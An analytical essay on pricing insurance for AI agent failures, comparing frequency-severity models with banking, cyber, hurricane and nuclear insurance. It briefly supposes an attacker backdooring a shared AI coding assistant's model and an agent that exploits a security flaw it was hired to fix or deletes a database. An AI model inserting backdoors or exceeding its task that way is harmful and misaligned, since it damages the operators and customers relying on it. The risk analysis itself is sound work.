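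Horizons in real work may also be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

None of these figures gives an insurer a loss rate. The fleet has one costly incident per 100,000 tasks, while METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. The horizon suggests how quickly to discount old data, but not whether to raise or lower the premium.

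### Whether the worst losses are growing

Trout and colleagues see incidents per unit of use falling but the worst incidents becoming more costly. Their main evidence for the rising costs is a series of cases that begins in 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that recent wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

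These cases are weak evidence of a trend. Air Canada had to pay $482, while the other sums are what plaintiffs are claiming or might receive. Air Canada's case also may not have been the costliest AI failure of its year. None of the cases involves an agent that caused damage through software tools.

The largest loss tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the severity distribution stays the same. For a Pareto tail with tail index α, the typical largest of n losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The incident index rose 3.77-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the number of losses rose by the same factor, the typical largest loss would be 2.4 times as big at α = 1.5 and 6.7 times as big at α = 0.7.

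Trout and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI's capabilities improved faster than its reliability. They point to Anthropic's Mythos models as well, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. This evidence makes larger losses plausible, but it doesn't measure what incidents cost.

A direct test would compare the tail of dollar losses from one year to the next, but this would be hard even with good records. Suppose the fleet's operator knew the cost of all 100 incidents in each of two years, and its estimate of α fell from 1.5 to 1.2. The difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Yet the lower α would raise the estimated 1,000-year loss nearly sevenfold.

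If Trout and colleagues are right on both counts, claims records could seriously mislead an insurer. Suppose the fleet's incidents fall from 100 a year to 20 while α falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The expected annual loss drops from $3 million to $1.2 million, but the 1,000-year loss rises from $21.5 million to $38 million. An insurer that looked only at the expected loss would cut its price even though it needed more capital.

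### A premium formula for agents

Because claims data are scarce and soon out of date, Trout and colleagues propose a formula that can run on other inputs:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident. Estimates would come from incident records and from similar losses that did not involve AI, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same liability as an employee who does. Red teaming would help set the upper end of the cost range.

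Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Insurers would estimate it from test results until they have enough claims. Exposure is the amount of use.

The system factor adjusts for design and safeguards. Trout and colleagues would give a larger discount for a design that prevents untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions than for a filter that tries to recognise attacks. They note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. The sector factor makes an agent in financial services more expensive to insure than the same agent in stock control.

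For the fleet, the first three terms multiply to $3 million, as before. Multiplying by a system factor of 0.8, a sector factor of 1.5 and an accumulation loading of 1.25, all invented, gives $4.5 million. Dividing by 0.9 for a 10% profit margin gives a premium of $5 million, before any deductible or limit.

The factors can overlap. If the evaluation ran the fleet with its safeguards switched on, the measured probability already includes their effect, and a discount for safeguards would count that effect twice. The sector factor would also double count if the severity figure comes from financial firms. The formula also has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, which could be high with frequent testing.

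The accumulation loading could outweigh every other adjustment. In the earlier example, 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, so expected claims are $10 million whether or not the operators share a failure. If the insurer holds capital equal to the 99.9% value at risk and pays investors 6% a year on the part above expected claims, the loading is 1.07 when losses are independent and 6.9 when half of each operator's chance of loss comes from one shared failure. Trout and colleagues say this loading is the most uncertain term.

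One proposal is for insurers to keep the inputs current by repeating the tests about every quarter and auditing all controls once a year. Later, model providers and cloud companies could send insurers usage data directly, including the model version, how often the provider blocks requests and which tools the agents call. An insurer could then see, before the policy came up for renewal, that a customer-support agent had started giving financial advice.

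### Whether test scores predict claims

The proposal works only if systems that do badly in tests also produce more or larger claims. No published study appears to show this for agents. Trout and colleagues themselves say insurers will learn from early audits which evaluations are most predictive. Zhu says developers' evaluations help identify how losses could happen but are not actuarial loss experience.

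There is some indirect support for using test results in pricing. Tests can distinguish between systems that look alike from outside. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar age and ability, the results varied greatly, apparently because their safeguards differed. OpenAI's simulated deployments also forecast misbehaviour fairly well, though they did not forecast losses.

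Trout and colleagues also point to property insurance, where insurers set prices using scores for local fire services. Those scores describe equipment and water supplies that change slowly, and insurers can check them against decades of fires.

Trout and colleagues' evidence from cyber insurance is less convincing than it looks. The best quarter of insurers consistently have loss ratios (claims and defence costs as a share of premiums) more than 20% below the market's, which the paper attributes partly to careful selection and help with security. But it sorts the insurers by loss ratio, so the best quarter would have lower ratios than the market even if the insurers differed only in luck.

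An insurer could test the link by comparing claims from customers with good and poor scores. Suppose that 5% of the good scorers and 10% of the poor scorers make a claim each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need about 75 claims, which is a year of claims from nearly 1,000 customers. A smaller insurer could collect the claims over several years, but the agents and the tests would change in the meantime.

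### The part of the tail without a probability

In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re argued that no model can price much of the AI and cyber tail. It drew on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Gen Re illustrates the difference with an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg, in which two urns each hold 20 marbles. One urn contains a single amber marble, so a bet on drawing amber has a 1 in 20 chance of winning and can be priced fairly. Nobody knows how many marbles in the other urn are amber.

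Gen Re imagines an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 premium and a $2 million limit. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer can expect to pay $50 million in claims out of $150 million in premiums, and its own records support the estimate.

Suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker corrupts its underlying model so that the code it suggests contains a backdoor. No insurer has a record of such an event, so a frequency-severity model could produce an expected cost only from an assumed probability. The insurer can calculate only the most it could pay, which is 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion.

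Gen Re concludes that the insurer should control this exposure through policy wording. A sub-limit, a lower limit for one kind of loss, could cap payments for a shared software failure at $100,000 per policy. The event would then cost at most $400 million, or 267% of annual premiums. Ordinary claims would bring the total to 300% of premiums, about the level at which many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying. If the failed software were missing from the insurer's list of shared suppliers, all 10,000 customers could be affected, and the maximum would be $1 billion.

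The insurer can set the cap without estimating the probability of an event, but it still needs that estimate to set the premium. If it charges each of the 4,000 customers $1,000 a year for this cover, it collects $4 million and breaks even only if a $400 million event happens no more than once a century. Losses above the sub-limit fall on the customers. If each lost $2 million, they would bear $7.6 billion of the $8 billion total.

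Experts could supply a probability, and years without an event would provide some evidence. But ten such years show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 events a year. Even that assumes the rate stayed constant, whereas the rate for AI agents changes as people modify them.

### How insurers cover what they cannot estimate

Insurers can still sell cover if they charge for a range of probabilities and limit what they would lose by being wrong. Suppose Gen Re's insurer thinks the backdoor event happens somewhere between once in 200 years and once in 20. The expected cost per exposed customer is:

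| Limit for the event | Once in 200 years | Once in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $10,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
| $100,000 | $500 a year | $5,000 a year |

The uncertainty under the full limit is several times the average premium of $15,000. The insurer could charge for the worst case with the sub-limit, though customers might not want to pay $5,000 for so little cover.

Short policies limit how far the risk can drift before the insurer sets a new price. If the incident rate doubles every 16 months, it rises 68% during a one-year policy but only 14% during a three-month one. But the customer then has to accept a new price, or a refusal, every three months. Short policies also don't protect the insurer from a disaster in the first week.

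Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers set remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s with very little data, so a shortage of claims doesn't always prevent good pricing. But they estimate that nuclear technology takes about 50 years to go through the cycle that agents go through in eight months.

Exclusions remove a type of loss from a policy's coverage. Trout and colleagues recommend them for failures at the companies that supply AI models, until insurers can price those failures. To apply such an exclusion, an insurer must establish whether the supplier's model or the customer's own settings caused the loss. This may be impossible without good logs, in which case uncertainty that would have affected the price leads to a dispute over the claim instead.

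### What insurers offered in late 2026

Most cover for AI losses still comes from policies that do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimated that these policies accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026. Insurers have begun to remove some of this cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One of them, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026).

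The form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code. Agents built on language models fit this definition, although an agent that deletes a database does a different kind of damage from a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. Lyons gives a less clear case, an AI camera system that passes a whole run of defective products. Lawyers could argue over whether a pass mark is a "response".

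W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own AI exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies and that most customers have not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company sells evidence to help underwriters price AI, so it would benefit from demand for new cover.

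A smaller market sells cover written specifically for AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re has insured companies since 2018 against model drift, a decline in a model's performance as real-world data change. Armilla, which launched a product backed by Lloyd's in April 2025, emphasises false outputs and wider AI liability. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) entered the market publicly in July 2025. Leung and colleagues relied on public materials, including advertising, so their results show what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay.

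Dedicated policies have limits of up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider 10 to 100 times too low for the largest deployments. They also describe the products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. A $50 million limit would cover the invented fleet's 1,000-year loss if α is 1.5, but only about a third of it if α is 1.2. New sellers are still entering the market. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes one, a start-up that raised $10 million and plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

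Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies instead of excluding AI. Reuters reported in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording for agents. QBE treats AI as amplifying cyber risk, so its policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is harder to determine when there is no intruder, as in the PocketOS deletion. The same difficulty could arise if a company let an agent into its network to repair security flaws and the agent exploited one, exposing customers' data.

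Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not classify as a cyber event. The insured company would then need cover under another policy, and a general liability policy with the new AI exclusion would probably not pay.

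## How these models performed in banking, cyber insurance and catastrophe insurance

Agent insurance is too new to have a track record, but banks and insurers have used frequency-severity models, or closely related models, on four other risks for long enough to compare the estimates with what happened.

### Banks' capital models

Under Basel II, large banks used their own models to calculate capital that was supposed to cover their operational losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

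Operational risk includes legal costs, and after the 2008 financial crisis these became the largest operational losses banks had ever had. In 2012, five US mortgage lenders agreed to a $25 billion settlement over foreclosure abuses. JPMorgan Chase settled for $13 billion in 2013 and Bank of America for $16.65 billion in 2014, both mainly over mortgage securities that they, or firms they had bought, sold before the crisis. A bank that fitted a model to its losses up to 2007 would have had no losses of that size in its data.

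Most of the misconduct took place before 2008, but the banks paid the largest settlements five years or more later. For years, their loss records left out costs they had already incurred. When the settlements entered the data, they raised the modelled capital for business that some of the banks had already given up.

The settlements also had a common cause. Berger, Curti and colleagues (2018) used supervisory data on large US banks to argue, in *Operational Risk Is More Systemic than You Think*, that operational losses threaten financial stability. Modellers usually treated these losses as specific to one bank.

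In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed replacing the banks' models, and the simpler methods that other banks used, with one standard formula. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios". Variation in the results is unsurprising, because the choice of severity distribution alone can change the estimate of a 1,000-year loss by a factor of 40. *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management* (Schwartz, 2016) also quotes a complaint that the existing framework had left some banks with too little capital.

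These reasons do not include a failed forecast, and regulators could hardly have tested the 99.9% figure directly. Suppose they had followed 30 banks for ten years. If every model was right, they would have expected 0.3 losses above the modelled level, so most likely they would have seen none. If the true chance of exceeding that level was ten times higher, they would have expected three, but would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none. These calculations assume that the banks' losses were independent, which the mortgage settlements were not.

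The Committee adopted its final formula in December 2017. A bank first calculates a base amount B from its income, then multiplies it by

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

where L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. When L equals B, the multiplier is 1. If the bank's losses double from there, its capital rises by 24%. In a frequency-severity model with a tail index of 1.2, twice as many losses of the same kind would raise the 1,000-year loss by 78%. A bank with no losses at all still holds 54% of the base amount. Countries may also fix the multiplier at 1, which removes past losses from the calculation altogether, and the European Union and the United Kingdom chose to do so.

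### Whether past losses predict later ones

In *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (2016), Federal Reserve economists Curti and Migueis tested whether simple measures of a bank's loss history predict its later bad outcomes. They used quantile regression to predict a high percentile of losses instead of the average. Past losses did predict later exposure, and measures of loss frequency did so especially well.

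That result makes sense if severities have a heavy tail. A bank's average loss over a few years depends mostly on whether it had a huge one, while its loss count is much steadier. Similarly, a single large loss could double the average cost for the operator of the invented fleet but would barely change its count of 100 incidents.

In *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk*, Curti and Migueis (2023) found that banks' past losses are informative about their future losses, even after controlling for a wide range of financial characteristics. The journal version reports that this holds for every type of operational loss. Curti, Migueis and Robert Stewart, all Federal Reserve economists, proposed that banks use both their size and their loss history to project losses under stress, according to *Fed economists float new way to project op risk losses*.

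None of this validates estimates of a 1,000-year loss, because loss histories can show that one bank is riskier than another without showing how much either could lose in its worst year.

Curti and Migueis suggest that past losses reflect traits that are hard to measure, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. These traits probably change slowly. An operator of AI agents has a risk culture too, but its incident rate also depends on the underlying model, which the model's provider may replace several times a year. Past incidents may therefore be more useful for identifying careless operators than for predicting how many incidents each operator will have next year.

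### Cyber insurers and the ransomware surge

Two global cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. US cyber insurers' average loss ratio that year was only 32%, but this is weak evidence that they had allowed for such an event in their prices, because most of the NotPetya losses fell on property insurers, whose policies did not mention cyberattacks.

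Their ratio then rose to about 35% in 2018, 45% in 2019 and 67% in 2020, according to US state insurance regulators. Criminals had turned from locking individuals' computers to attacking companies. They set ransoms according to what each company could pay, and increasingly stole data as well. Frequency and severity rose together, which an insurer working from 2017 claims would not have expected.

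Companies' hurried move to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic explains part of the surge, but the ratio had already risen by about 13 percentage points before the pandemic began. Trout and colleagues put more weight on competition for customers, which they think left insurers with too little leverage to demand basic protections such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Earlier minimum requirements might have reduced the surge.

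Loss ratios varied widely around the average, from about 25% to 114% among the 20 largest US cyber insurers in 2020. The insurer with the lowest ratio kept about three-quarters of its premiums before expenses, while the one with the highest paid out more than it collected. Luck accounts for some of this gap. For comparison, only about 5% of the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies between 2015 and 2017 had ratios above 100%.

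Insurers responded by raising prices. The broker Marsh reported that US cyber prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier. Insurers also cut limits and refused customers with weak security. US cyber premiums grew by about 74% in 2021, but the loss ratio was 66%, almost unchanged from 2020. Insurers earn each premium over the policy year, so earned premiums grew more slowly than 74%, and claims must have grown by roughly half. In 2022 the loss ratio fell below 50%, and prices later fell too.

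The insurers' estimates were therefore wrong by about a factor of two, but most insurers survived comfortably. They discovered the error quickly because ransomware victims file claims within weeks, and they could charge more within a year because policies are short. They had also limited how much they could lose. Trout and colleagues report that insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, and that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's loss in an average breach. Good loss ratios show that insurers can price the part of the risk they agree to cover, but they are little evidence about whether insurers could price the rest.

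### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992, property insurers mostly estimated hurricane losses by averaging claims from the previous few decades. Those decades were unusually calm in Florida. No major hurricane (category 3 or above) had struck the south-east of the state since Betsy in 1965, and developers had meanwhile built many houses along the coast.

Such growth can mislead an insurer even if the number of storms is typical. If the value of insured property doubles every ten years, a plain 30-year average of claims is only 42% of the current expected loss. Trending corrects for this, but only if the actuary knows how much property has been added and where.

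Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. The costliest hurricane before it, Hugo in 1989, had cost them about $4 billion. In 1986, an industry research group had studied how insurers would cope with two $7 billion hurricanes, which seemed a severe test. Eleven insurers failed after Andrew. Allstate survived, but it paid out about $500 million more than all the profit it had made in Florida in 53 years.

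One small firm, Applied Insurance Research, had come much closer. Karen Clark had founded it in 1987 to estimate losses from simulated storms. Within hours of the landfall, the firm told its clients that losses could exceed $13 billion, which many insurers found hard to believe. It based its simulated storms on a century of weather records and used current data on buildings. The advantage of this method was that it included houses built since the last big storm, which old claims could not cover.

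After Hurricane Andrew, simulated-event models became standard among insurers and reinsurers, and in 1995 Florida set up a commission to review the ones insurers used to set rates.

### Two later misses by storm models

After Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, the main modelling firms' first estimates of insured losses were mostly between $9 billion and $26 billion, but the final figure was about $41 billion. The models estimated wind damage better than the losses that followed. New Orleans flooded when its levees failed, and builders and materials became so scarce that every repair cost more. Insurers had also given the modellers poor data on some buildings.

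The second error was an overestimate. In 2006, Risk Management Solutions, one of the largest modelling firms, consulted a panel of hurricane scientists and concluded that the next five years would be more active than the long-run average. It raised its estimate of expected annual losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by about 40%. No major hurricane struck the United States in those five years or the six that followed.

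Five years without a major hurricane strike are only weak evidence against the forecast. Major hurricanes had struck about six times a decade, and at that rate a five-year gap had a 5% chance. If the rate had been 40% higher, the chance would have been 1.5%, so the evidence favours the old rate by only about three to one. Even with more than a century of records, hurricane modellers could not quickly tell whether an expert adjustment had improved their estimate of the event rate.

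### The odds of a nuclear accident

Trout and colleagues praise nuclear insurers' pricing based on one comparison. They say that insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000, and that a later study found the insurers' figure had the right order of magnitude.

The 1 in 400 comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They inferred it from the premiums that insurers charged:

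P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

Here P is the yearly probability of an accident large enough to use up the policy's limit, R is the premium, F is the share of losses that come from such accidents, N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, and S is the limit. A adjusts for refunds, investment income and similar items. For property cover from the main commercial pool, R was $1.0 million to $1.75 million, F was 75%, N was 30% and S was $300 million. If A is 1, P is between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327. Chernick and colleagues adjusted for A, also compared liability cover, and settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

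These premiums were for 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. The accident also accounts for the 75% in the formula. By then, US reactors of the standard light-water type had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident. An insurer could have derived a figure near 1 in 400 from that record, so its premium was not a forecast of the accident.

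Premiums from before the Three Mile Island accident are a fairer test. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* describes 1973 testimony by Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, at a licensing hearing for the plant. Insurers charged $1,000 a year per $1 million for their top layer of liability cover. About 58% of that was available for claims, which implies an annual chance of 1 in 1,700 that they would have to pay out the cover. For an accident costing $25 million, the settlement amount at the time, the premiums implied a chance of 1 in 1,060. Wood compares this with one accident in about 500 reactor-years and concludes that the insurers were off by a factor of two.

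The insurance pools ultimately paid more, about $71 million according to the NRC's *nuclear insurance* backgrounder. That amount reaches the top layer, where the premiums implied a chance of 1 in 1,700, so the error grows to a factor of more than three.

The insurers still did better than the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Wood read the study as implying that an accident costing $25 million would happen once in 33,000 reactor-years. Seeing one accident in 500 reactor-years is about 20 times as likely under the insurers' rate as under the study's. Engineers made the study's estimates by tracing every sequence of failures they could think of. Wood points out that nobody can be sure such a list is complete, and that any omission makes the estimate too low.

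But the comparison depends on one accident. By the exact Poisson interval, one event in 517 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from 1 in 93 to 1 in 20,400. That range just includes the government's figure of 1 in 20,000. The government's figure was also for a melted reactor core, while the insurers' was for a very large claim, and Chernick and colleagues warn that the two are not strictly comparable.

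A premium is also an imperfect guide to what an insurer believes. Wood reports that the manager of the nuclear pools said no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. The 1 in 1,700 figure may reflect a minimum price more than an estimate of risk.

Later experience makes the 1 in 400 rate look too pessimistic. US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another core melt, whereas that rate implies at least ten. Safety probably improved. After Three Mile Island, the plants' operators set up an institute, backed by a mutual insurer, to inspect one another's plants and share incident data. Trout and colleagues credit these changes with a sharp fall in serious incidents. The 1 in 400 rate roughly matched the record up to 1981, but if they are right, the changes made it a poor guide to the next 40 years.

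### How agents compare

| | Data on losses | Stability | Independence | Understanding of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank operational losses | Tens of thousands, but few huge ones | Shifts with the law and the business | Poor in a crisis | Limited |
| Cyber claims | Thousands a year | Attackers change methods within months | Poor when customers share software | Partial |
| US hurricanes | Over a century of storms | Storm rates change slowly, property faster | Good between years, poor between neighbours | Strong physics |
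| US nuclear accidents | One core melt at a light-water power reactor | Slow change, with a break after 1979 | Fairly good between plants | Strong physics, incomplete lists of failures |
| AI agent incidents | Few public costs | Can change with each model update | Poor when operators share a model | Limited |

The risk from AI agents most resembles cyber risk, but insurers have less data on it. For ordinary incidents, such as a deleted database at one company, an insurer could start with a rough price and a low limit, then correct the price each year, as cyber insurers did. This works because the company notices the loss quickly and the insurer pays many small claims. Reaching an accurate price may still take a long time. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber market took about 20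 years to mature, and says that insurers never developed a reliable way to verify what their customers' systems were doing.

Lawsuits over agents' advice or decisions could instead follow the banks' pattern. If a court rules in 2031 that companies owe compensation for advice their agents gave in 2026, the losses will have built up for five years without appearing in anyone's claims. Insurers could not recover those losses by raising the next year's premium.

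The risk of a failure shared by many operators most resembles hurricane risk in Florida before Andrew, when there were few large losses on record and exposure was growing fast. Insurers could map that exposure, as the storm modellers did. But the event rates would still depend on experts' lists of what could go wrong, and the lists for New Orleans and for nuclear reactors both proved incomplete.
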